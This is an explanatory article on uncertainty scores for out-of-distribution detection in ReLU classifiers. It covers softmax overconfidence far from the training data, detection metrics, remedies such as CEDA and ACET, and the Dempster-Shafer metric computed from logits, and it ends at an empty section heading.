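# Logit-based uncertainty scores and the Dempster-Shafer metric in ReLU networks

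## What are logits and softmax probabilities, and what is out-of-distribution detection?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. It usually also produces a number between 0 and 1 that people read as its confidence. The classifier assigns a class even when the input belongs to none of them. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski et al., 2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of a bird. Because "bird" is not a possible answer, the classifier outputs "cat" or "dog", possibly with high confidence.

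Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means detecting inputs, like the bird, that come from a different source than the training data. The detectors that need the least computation require no second network or retraining, because they compute an uncertainty score from numbers the classifier already produces. The Dempster-Shafer metric is one such score. It uses the logits, which are the raw class scores from the last layer, while the most common score uses the probabilities that the softmax function computes from the logits. Softmax discards some of the information in the logits, so the choice of score might matter.

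### From an input to a probability

A ReLU network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each sum. Every layer except the last then replaces negative results with zero. This function, max(0, t), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

Take a toy network with two input numbers, three hidden units and three classes, and give it the input x = (1, 2). Suppose the hidden units compute:

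- h_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1) = 2
- h_2 = max(0, x_1 − x_2) = 0
- h_3 = max(0, x_2 − 1) = 1

The vector h = (2, 0, 1) holds the hidden features of this input. The last layer has a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class k, and the logit of class k is z_k = w_k·h + b_k. Softmax divides exp(z_k) by the sum of these exponentials over all K classes.

| Class | w_k | b_k | Logit z_k | exp(z_k) | Softmax probability |
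|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| Dog | (0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| Rabbit | (0, 2, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The exponentials add up to 23.80, the probabilities add up to 1, and the predicted class is "cat". A real image classifier has millions of weights, but it ends with the same two steps.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to each logit, giving (13, 11, 10), leaves the probabilities unchanged because the common factor exp(10) cancels. Doubling the logits to (6, 2, 0) doubles the differences and raises the probability of "cat" from 0.84 to 0.98. This kind of growth drives the softmax output of a ReLU network towards certainty far from the training data.

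Training sets the weights by minimizing a loss, normally the cross-entropy. For one example it is −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class y and the logarithm is natural. The loss on the toy input is −log 0.844 = 0.17 if the correct class is cat and −log 0.042 = 3.17 if it is rabbit. The loss never reaches zero, so even when the network already classifies an example correctly, widening the gap between the correct class's logit and the others lowers the loss further. Training averages the loss over only the training examples, none of which are birds.

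### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of unfamiliar input

Softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest softmax probability, here 0.844. Subtracting it from 1 gives an uncertainty score of 0.156. Any such score s(x) can be turned into a detector by picking a threshold λ and flagging the input as OOD when s(x) ≥ λ. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for its benchmark. With λ = 0.3, the toy input is not flagged. A lower threshold catches more OOD inputs but also wrongly flags more in-distribution inputs.

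Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, advises against training a second classifier to recognize OOD inputs unless the unfamiliar inputs are known in advance. Such a classifier tends to do well on the kinds of OOD data in its training set and fail on other kinds, and no training set can cover them all.

What counts as OOD depends on the training set. Many image experiments train on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and SVHN is far-OOD. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same style in 100 different classes. Both CIFAR sets are subsets of one larger collection, so style helps a detector very little in telling them apart. SVHN contains house numbers from street-view photographs. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) defines near-OOD images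 as differing from the training images in meaning, and far-OOD images as also differing obviously in appearance. The same pairings were still standard in 2026, for example in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

For ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, near-OOD and far-OOD are harder to separate by meaning. Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, so the far-OOD sets are easier by construction.

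### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives these uncertainty scores to six inputs.

| Input | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | In-distribution | 0.05 |
| B | In-distribution | 0.16 |
| C | In-distribution | 0.60 |
| D | OOD | 0.30 |
| E | OOD | 0.50 |
| F | OOD | 0.65 |

The usual measure of OOD detection is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs correctly flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, so for a small sample it can be computed by counting pairs. The OOD inputs D, E and F form nine pairs with the in-distribution inputs A, B and C. D and E each outscore A and B but not C, and F outscores all three, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Chance performance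 is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

The count depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all six or taking their logarithms leaves the AUROC at 7/9. Two scores that are increasing functions of each other therefore always have the same AUROC.

The false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, is the share of familiar inputs a detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. With only three OOD inputs, the detector must catch all of them, which requires a threshold of 0.30. It then also flags C, one of the three familiar inputs, so the FPR@95 is one in three. If familiar inputs counted as the positives instead, the threshold would have to be just above 0.60 to let A, B and C through. D and E would also pass, for a rate of two in three. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, and FPR@95 figures are comparable only when they use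 the same convention.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the same thing. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. In order from the highest score, precision is 1 at F, 2/3 at E and 3/4 at D, for an average of 0.81. With the familiar inputs as positives, the same scores give 0.87. AUPR also changes with the share of positives in the test set, which is roughly the AUPR of a random detector.

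### The softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made softmax confidence the standard point of comparison in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They tested whether it could detect both misclassified inputs and inputs from a different data set in ordinary image, text and speech classifiers, and found that it mostly could. Softmax confidence separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95, and handwritten digits from letters in various typefaces with an AUROC of 0.85.

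The probabilities were poor guides on their own because they could be high even for out-of-distribution inputs. The digit classifier's average confidence on random noise was 91%, but its confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 0.90. These networks used GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. The weakest result came from a part-of-speech tagger that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on newspaper text and tested on blogs. Its average confidence on the blog words was 93%, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

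The baseline scored somewhat lower in later benchmarks on standard image sets. Zhang and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 0.880 on near-OOD sets and 0.907 on far-OOD sets for a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, trained on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the averages were 0.803 on near-OOD sets and 0.778 on far-OOD sets, so far-OOD images are not always easier to detect.

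### Calibration, error detection and OOD detection

A good confidence number could mean several things, and a score can do well at one of them and badly at the others.

A classifier is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence, about 80% of the predictions are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. Calibration on familiar data does not carry over to unfamiliar data. Valdenegro-Toro shows that calibration error grows as image corruption gets worse, across several methods for estimating uncertainty.

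Error detection, also called failure prediction, tests whether a classifier gives its wrong predictions lower confidence than its right ones on familiar inputs. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish errors from correct predictions. In practice, too, better calibration can fail to improve error detection. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-100 with a modified loss called focal loss. This cut the calibration error from 15.0% to 5.7%, but the AUROC for detecting errors fell slightly, from 0.849 to 0.846.

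A score that works well for OOD detection does not necessarily work well for catching errors. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues found that softmax confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.901. The maximum logit and the energy score, which are both computed directly from the logits and used for OOD detection, did worse, with AUROCs of 0.850 and 0.847.

Their explanation is geometric and can be illustrated with two classes that form neighboring bell curves on a line. Errors happen in the middle, where the curves overlap and the larger class probability is low, so softmax confidence is the right thing to threshold. An OOD input may also fall in the middle, where softmax confidence catches it too. But it may equally fall far out to one side, where there are no training examples but one class is much more probable than the other, so softmax confidence is high. A measure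 of how common such inputs are in the training data compared with everywhere else would help there, but it is of little use for finding mistakes between overlapping classes.

A deployed system has to reject both misclassified and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, as *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues in criticizing the habit of studying them in separate literatures. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) propose using one score to decide whether the input is familiar and another to decide whether to trust the label, each with its own threshold. The gains over softmax confidence alone were modest. On CIFAR-100 with far-OOD inputs mixed in, the best F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here for accepting correct predictions) rose from 57.0% to at most 59.2%. With near-OOD inputs, it rose from 67.4% to 67.7%.

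### Noisy labels and missing data

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a widely cited introduction to the older distinction behind the two kinds of failure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a blurred photograph could show either animal or annotators disagree about the label. More examples of the same sort do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, a training set has 100 dogs and one cat, and collecting more cats fixes the problem. OOD detection is about epistemic uncertainty, since an OOD input falls where the training data are missing.

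The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model and the features. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the definition of epistemic uncertainty as reducible. It gives a case where no amount of data from the place of deployment can supply the missing knowledge, but one sample from elsewhere would.

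Detection is difficult in practice because a single softmax output does not distinguish ambiguous inputs from out-of-distribution ones. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 may come from a blurred cat or from a bird. Valdenegro-Toro trained a digit classifier, gave it pictures of clothing, and scored each input by the entropy −Σ p_k log p_k, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. The AUROC was 0.97, about as good as such results get, but some malformed digits still had high entropy, and the classifier confidently labeled some of the clothes as digits.

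## Why does a ReLU network become certain far from its training data?

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs follows from the architecture and not only from poor training. When almost any input to a ReLU classifier is multiplied by a growing number α, the softmax probability of one class tends to 1, even though the input moves ever further from the training data. This happens because the logits change linearly with α once α is large enough, and softmax turns linearly growing gaps between logits into certainty.

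### Finitely many affine pieces

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network is either on, when its weighted sum is positive and passes through unchanged, or off, when it outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so its logits are an affine function of the input, z = Vx + a. For a network with two hidden layers,

V = W_3 Σ_2 W_2 Σ_1 W_1,

where the W's are the weight matrices and each Σ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The vector a collects the constants. N hidden units have at most 2^N on-off patterns, so there are finitely many such pieces. Each piece covers a polytope, a convex region with flat sides that may extend to infinity. Convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and max pooling all preserve this form, so it covers many standard image classifiers.

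The cat, dog and rabbit network from the previous section has three hidden units, which switch on the lines x_1 + x_2 = 1, x_1 = x_2 and x_2 = 1. These lines cut the plane into a triangle and six unbounded regions. The example input (1, 2) lies in an unbounded region where h_1 and h_3 are on and h_2 is off. There the logits are:

- Cat: x_1 + 2x_2 − 2
- Dog: 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 − 0.5
- Rabbit: −x_2 + 2

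The points αx for growing α form a ray from the origin. The ray may cross several regions, but it cannot return to one it has left, because each region is convex and so contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them (Lemma 3.1 of Hein and colleagues). On the ray through (1, 2), h_1 switches on at α = 1/3 and h_3 at α = 1/2, and no unit switches after that.

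### From linear gaps to certainty

In the last region, the logit of class k is αv_k + a_k, where the slope v_k is row k of V times x. Let c be the class with the largest slope. Its softmax probability is

p_c = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠c} exp(−α(v_c − v_k) + a_k − a_c)).

Every difference v_c − v_k is positive, so every exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and p_c tends to 1.

The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest slope. Theorem 3.1 therefore assumes that V has no two identical rows in any region. Ties then occur only for inputs x on a few hyperplanes, which have zero volume, so the theorem holds for "almost any" x.

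On the ray through (1, 2), the slopes are 5 for cat, 1.5 for dog and −2 for rabbit.

| α | Cat logit | Dog logit | Rabbit logit | Prediction | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | Rabbit | 0.481 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Cat | 0.844 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.5 | −2 | Cat | 0.9959 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | −4 | Cat | 0.99988 |
| 10 | 48 | 14.5 | −18 | Cat | 1 − 3 × 10^−15 |

Close to the origin, the constants still affect the prediction, and the network predicts "rabbit". Further out, only the slopes determine it. The proof doesn't depend on training, so more data or longer training can change which class the network predicts far out and how quickly softmax confidence approaches 1, but not the limit itself. The proof also uses only the differences between slopes, so with slopes of −1, −2 and −3, confidence would still tend to 1 even though every logit would fall without bound.

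The toy network breaks the theorem's condition in one direction. On the ray through (−2, −1), all three hidden units are off, so V is zero and its rows are identical. The logits stay at (0, 0, 1) and softmax confidence stays at 0.576 however large α gets. Hein and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a normally trained network, and where it does happen, the theorem fails only for inputs in that region. Identical rows in every outer region would be desirable, but Hein and colleagues knew of no way to enforce them in training.

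### Why temperature scaling and rejection do not help

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax, usually to improve calibration. With T = 10, the toy network's confidence at α = 1 drops from 0.844 to 0.391, but it rises to 0.965 at α = 10 and 0.999 at α = 20. The gaps between logits still grow with α, only ten times more slowly, so the far inputs still get higher confidence than the original input.

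A classifier with a reject option outputs no prediction when its confidence is below a threshold. Far enough along the ray, confidence exceeds any threshold below 1, so the classifier outputs a prediction.

Hein and colleagues concluded more broadly that techniques operating on the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs. Their proof supports this only for the softmax probabilities. The logits at α = 10 are very different from those at α = 1, so the proof leaves open how a logit-based score such as the Dempster-Shafer metric behaves on the same ray.

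### A network that becomes uncertain instead

Softmax does not produce this behavior by itself. A radial basis function (RBF) network also ends in a softmax, but its logits are

z_k = Σ_l c_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

a sum over the training points x_l with weights c_kl. Each term is a bump centered on one training point. Far from all of them every logit is close to zero, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K.

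Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues gives a sufficient distance. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let C be the largest value of Σ_l |c_jl − c_kl| over all pairs of classes j and k. Every probability is within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(C / log(1 + Kε)).

With three classes, γ = 1, C = 20 and ε = 0.01, a distance of about 2.6 is enough. So some classifiers do lose confidence far from their data. Hein and colleagues described proving a similar result for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

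### Images cannot grow forever

The theorem assumes an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Real unfamiliar images are also rarely scaled-up copies of familiar ones. Other inputs, such as time, have no such bound. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to disease prediction with time as an input, and finds that the limiting behavior already appears a few years beyond the observed time points.

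Hein and colleagues trained a LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and ResNets on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They generated images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest scaling factor α that gave 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median α was 1.5 for MNIST, 28.1 for SVHN, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

Most of these scaled images were no longer valid. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, each network still assigned a confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of the images. At α = 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values in uniform noise to the maximum, which produces a valid, nearly white image. The effect can therefore occur on valid images, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

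### Confidence on noise and foreign images

On unscaled inputs, the same networks were overconfident but not close to certain. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on SVHN and 0.764 on CIFAR-100. Its mean confidence on smoothed noise was 0.825, higher than on SVHN or CIFAR-100. The MNIST network was less confident on noise (0.463) than on handwritten letters (0.821). Softmax confidence still helped distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.850.

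Confidence failed as a detector when Hein and colleagues optimized the noise against it. Starting from a noise image, they changed each pixel by up to 0.3 to maximize the network's confidence. The resulting "adversarial noise" still looked like noise, but mean confidence on it was 1.000 for all four networks. The AUROC was at most 0.035, which means the networks were almost always more confident on the noise than on in-distribution images.

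### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues proposed two remedies that change the training but not the architecture. The first is confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Half of each training batch consists of noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, followed by smoothing. The loss on these images is the logarithm of the largest softmax probability, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable.

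The second, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), replaces each noise image with the nearby image that gets the highest confidence. Each training step searches for that image for 40 iterations, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and then trains the network to give it low confidence.

These are the mean confidences of the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Test images | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
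| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classroom photographs | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Both remedies reduced confidence on noise to 0.1, the minimum for ten classes, but only ACET withstood the adversarial search. Both also greatly improved detection of SVHN images, with ACET raising the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.981. Neither improved detection of CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, where the AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.850 with CEDA and 0.852 with ACET. Learning to be uncertain about noise apparently carries over to some foreign images but not to those that resemble the training classes. Neither remedy reduced classification accuracy. The test error was 8.87% for both the plain network and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET.

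Training with ACET can move a network's certainty further from the data but does not remove it, because the network is still a ReLU network and Theorem 3.1 still applies. The median α for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to 3 × 10^15 on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

ACET also proved less robust in later tests. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained it with real photographs in place of noise and attacked it with a stronger mix of search methods. The CIFAR-10 version separated unmodified SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.993, but this fell to 0.046 when the attack changed each pixel by at most 0.01.

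Their own solution changes the architecture. A second, smaller ReLU network estimates the probability q that the input is familiar, and the final probability of class k is

q p_k + (1 − q)/K.

The second network has only negative weights in its last layer, and its hidden units never output negative numbers. As the hidden units' outputs grow along a ray, they push the network's output down and q towards zero. Under a mild condition, every class probability then tends to 1/K, rather than one of them tending to 1. The combined model classified 94.99% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.01% for a plain network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class, whose probability provably dominates those of the original classes far from the data.

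### Other uncertainty measures and groups of networks

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis from the softmax confidence of a single network to three further uncertainty measures and to groups of networks. Ulmer and Cinà scale one feature of the input and hold the others fixed, because in hospital data a change in patients or protocols can shift individual measurements. The resulting ray again ends in a single polytope.

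The main assumption is that the matrix V has no zero entries there, so every logit goes to plus or minus infinity. If the column of V for the scaled feature also has no repeated entries, the probability of one class tends to 1, as in Theorem 3.1.

The theorem covers groups of networks, including ensembles (several separately trained networks), Monte Carlo dropout (one network run repeatedly with random units switched off) and other variational methods. All of these approximate a Bayesian average over possible weights. Ulmer and Cinà prove that if every network in the group satisfies the no-zeros assumption, four measures settle at a fixed level as the feature grows. The table gives that level for two made-up ensembles of five networks, where each network has become certain of one class out of three.

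| Uncertainty measure | Calculation | All five certain of "cat" | Three of "cat", two of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus softmax confidence | From the average probabilities | 0 | 0.40 |
| Predictive entropy | Entropy of the average probabilities | 0 | 0.67 |
| Class variance | Variance of each class's probability across networks, averaged over classes | 0 | 0.16 |
| Mutual information | Predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the single networks | 0 | 0.67 |

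The result follows from the affine form. Each network's probabilities converge, so their average across the networks converges too, and all four measures depend only on these probabilities.

This convergence does not need the no-zeros assumption, because the softmax of affine logits always converges along a ray. Ulmer and Cinà use the assumption for a stronger claim, that small changes to any feature stop affecting the probabilities in the limit, but it is too weak for that. Suppose the logits are x_1 + x_2 and x_1 + 2x_2, and x_1 grows. No coefficient is zero, but both logits rise equally fast, so the softmax converges to probabilities that still depend on x_2. The claim holds if the assumption also rules out repeated entries.

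An ensemble's uncertainty can level off at a high value, as it does for the divided ensemble in the table, and a sensible threshold would then flag the far inputs. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that the confidence of a Bayesian binary classifier can likewise settle at a constant below 1, though not necessarily at one half. The theorem shows that an ensemble's uncertainty stops growing with distance, at a level that depends on how much the networks happen to disagree, but this alone does not show that ensembles fail at OOD detection. Ulmer and Cinà accept that diverse ensembles could succeed in principle, and point to experiments in which they often did not.

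Their illustration uses the half-moons data, two interleaved crescents of points in the plane. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all produced open-ended areas of constant uncertainty stretching away from the 500 training points. These areas were less pronounced for an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ. The pattern did not hold along decision boundaries, where the prediction stays sensitive to small changes.

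The proofs cover only ReLU and other piecewise linear activations, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) also stresses. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether the proofs extend to GELU, which behaves like ReLU for large inputs but is curved near zero.

All four of their measures use softmax outputs rather than unnormalized logits. Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, later tested the Dempster-Shafer metric on text classifiers and remarked that it might avoid the saturation because it uses the logits.

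## What is the Dempster-Shafer metric and where does it come from?

The Dempster-Shafer metric is the uncertainty score

u = K / (K + Σ_k exp(z_k)),

where K is the number of classes and z_k is the logit of class k. For the cat, dog and rabbit network with logits (3, 1, 0), the exponentials add up to 23.80, so u = 3/26.80 = 0.112. The score always lies between 0 and 1 and falls whenever any logit rises.

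The metric is named after Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s. A 2018 paper on training networks to output evidence used the formula u = K/S, where S is the total evidence plus K. A 2020 paper replaced that evidence with the exponentials of ordinary logits. It gave a practical reason for the substitution but did not derive it from the theory.

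### Belief in sets of classes

Ordinary probability divides a total of 1 among single classes. Dempster-Shafer theory can also assign part of that total to a set of classes, when the evidence narrows the answer down to that set but no further. The share assigned to a set A is called its mass, written m(A). Mass on Θ, the set of all classes, represents ignorance because it is the share of belief that the evidence does not narrow down at all.

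Suppose a blurred photograph of an animal gives these masses:

- 0.5 on {cat}
- 0.2 on {cat, dog}
- 0.3 on Θ = {cat, dog, rabbit}

The belief in a set A is the total mass on A and its subsets. The plausibility of A is the total mass on all sets that share at least one class with A, which equals 1 minus the belief that the answer lies outside A.

| Set | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| {cat} | 0.5 | 1.0 |
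| {dog} | 0 | 0.5 |
| {rabbit} | 0 | 0.3 |
| {cat, dog} | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Nothing in the photograph counts against "cat", so its plausibility is 1 although the belief in it is only 0.5.

Suppose two other photographs have different evidence. The first has strong but evenly split evidence, with a mass of 1/3 on each single class. The second has no evidence, with a mass of 1 on Θ. Every class has belief and plausibility of 1/3 in the first case, but belief of 0 and plausibility of 1 in the second. A single probability vector would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for both. Descriptions of the theory sometimes blur this difference. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) describes mass on the whole set as the belief that any class is equally likely. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (Sulc, 2026) states explicitly that it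 means a lack of evidence, not equal odds.

Neither reading covers an input from outside the known classes, such as a photograph of a bird. In its standard form, the theory puts no mass on the empty set, so it assumes that the right answer is in Θ. Total ignorance then means that the input is a cat, a dog or a rabbit, with no indication of which. Using the mass on Θ to detect OOD inputs requires the further assumption that inputs from outside the known classes also provide little evidence for any of them.

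### Combining evidence

Dempster's rule combines masses from independent sources. Say one source puts 0.8 on {cat} and 0.2 on Θ, and another puts 0.6 on {dog} and 0.4 on Θ. The rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and gives the product to the classes that the two sets share:

- {cat}: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- {dog}: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- Θ: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08
- No shared class: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

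The last product, 0.48, is the conflict between the sources. Dempster's rule discards it and divides each remaining product by 1 − 0.48, which gives 0.615 for {cat}, 0.231 for {dog} and 0.154 for Θ.

Ronald Yager proposed a different rule in 1987, which adds the conflict to Θ. It would raise the ignorance in this example from 0.154 to 0.56. Sulc compared the two rules in image classifiers that combine three sets of masses per image. On the 10% of CIFAR-10 test images that human annotators disagreed about most, the average mass on Θ was 0.044 with Yager's rule and 0.005 with Dempster's. Although the masses differed in size, they ranked the images by human disagreement about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.278 for Yager's rule and 0.263 for Dempster's.

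### Evidence as a count

The formula u = K/S comes from subjective logic, an offshoot of Dempster-Shafer theory that puts mass only on single classes and on Θ. Sensoy and colleagues use it in the following form. Each class k has evidence e_k ≥ 0, and

- S = Σ_k (e_k + 1)
- the belief in class k is b_k = e_k / S
- the uncertainty is u = K / S.

The beliefs and u add up to 1, so u is the mass on Θ.

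The same evidence values e_k define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability vectors, with parameters α_k = e_k + 1. With no evidence, every α_k is 1 and all probability vectors are equally likely. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) explain in *Prior and Posterior Networks* that when Bayes' rule updates such a distribution, each observation of class k adds 1 to α_k. In this setting, e_k is the number of times class k has been observed.

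For example, suppose six people label a photograph "cat", three label it "dog" and none choose the third class. The evidence is (6, 3, 0), the Dirichlet parameters are (7, 4, 1) and S is 12. The beliefs are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and u is 0.25. The expected class probabilities are α_k / S, or 0.583, 0.333 and 0.083. With 600 votes for "cat" and 300 for "dog", u drops to 0.003.

The split and empty cases also have different values of u, even though the expected probabilities are 1/3 each in both. With 300 votes for each class, u is 0.003, and with no votes it is 1.

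Subjective logic is less expressive than the full Dempster-Shafer theory. It can't assign mass to {cat, dog}, so it can't represent evidence that rules out "rabbit" without favoring "cat" or "dog". As Sulc notes, the gap between belief and plausibility is also the same for every class, equal to u.

The value of u also depends on the number of classes. In an example from Sensoy and colleagues, a ten-class problem with 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others has u = 10/50 = 0.2. With three classes, the same evidence gives u = 3/43, or about 0.07. Every class starts with a parameter of 1, so more classes mean more prior weight relative to the evidence. Sulc writes this weight as a separate constant W, which makes the uncertainty W / (W + Σ_k e_k). For fixed evidence, changing W changes the uncertainty values but not how they rank the inputs, so it doesn't affect the AUROC.

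A new photograph comes with no votes to count, so Sensoy and colleagues trained a neural network to output the evidence e_k for each class k. They replaced the softmax with a layer that cannot output negative numbers, such as a ReLU.

### From evidence to exponentiated logits

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, introduced SNGP, a network altered so that its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. They trained it with ordinary cross-entropy, so it has logits and softmax probabilities but no evidence outputs. To score OOD inputs, they used the "so-called Dempster-Shafer metric", citing Sensoy and colleagues, but computed the evidence from the logits as e_k = exp(z_k).

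Liu and colleagues give the formula and a short justification in an appendix on evaluation. In a distance-aware model, the size of the logits reflects the distance from the training data. The metric changes with this size, while softmax confidence loses the information when it divides by the sum of the exponentials. They also report that the metric worked better in practice for a distance-aware model, but they used it for every model in their image comparison, including ordinary networks to which the argument does not apply.

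"Size" has to mean the signed value of the logits, because logits of (−3, −3, −3) have a greater magnitude than (0, 0, 0) but give a larger u. The table compares exponential and ReLU evidence for the same logits.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | u with e_k = max(0, z_k) | u with e_k = exp(z_k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−7, −9, −10) | 0.844 | 1 | 0.9996 |
| (−3, −3, −3) | 0.333 | 1 | 0.953 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 1 | 0.5 |
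| (3, 1, 0) | 0.844 | 0.429 | 0.112 |
| (13, 11, 10) | 0.844 | 0.081 | 0.000006 |

With ReLU evidence, zero logits mean no evidence and u = 1. With the exponential, a zero logit counts as one unit of evidence, so zero logits give u = K/(K + K) = 1/2 for any K. The metric approaches 1 only if all logits become very negative. This matters for distance-aware models such as SNGP, because the logits of the exact Gaussian process that SNGP approximates return to zero far from the data. The metric there would be 1/2, which is hard to interpret as half ignorance and half belief. It can still be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, provided that familiar ones score lower.

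One advantage of the exponential is that it distinguishes between negative logits, whereas ReLU evidence gives u = 1 for all three top rows.

Adding 1 to the exponentials also changes the class probabilities. For logits (3, 1, 0), the expected probabilities of the Dirichlet distribution are 0.787, 0.139 and 0.075, while the softmax probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. In general, the expected probability of class k is (1 − u)p_k + u/K, a weighted average of the softmax probability p_k and the uniform probability 1/K. Liu and colleagues kept the softmax probabilities for prediction and used u only as a score.

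Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, do not mention the substitution and credit the formula with exp(z_k) directly to Sensoy and colleagues. They use the metric because softmax probabilities saturate in ReLU networks, and they do not require a distance-aware model. The later, extended SNGP paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), keeps the original argument and likens the metric to the energy score. But its main results use softmax confidence, and the metric appears only in an appendix.

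The word "metric" is also misleading. In mathematics, a metric gives the distance between two points. The Dempster-Shafer metric takes one input and returns one number, so it is a metric only in the loose sense of a measurement.

### Does exp(z_k) deserve the name evidence?

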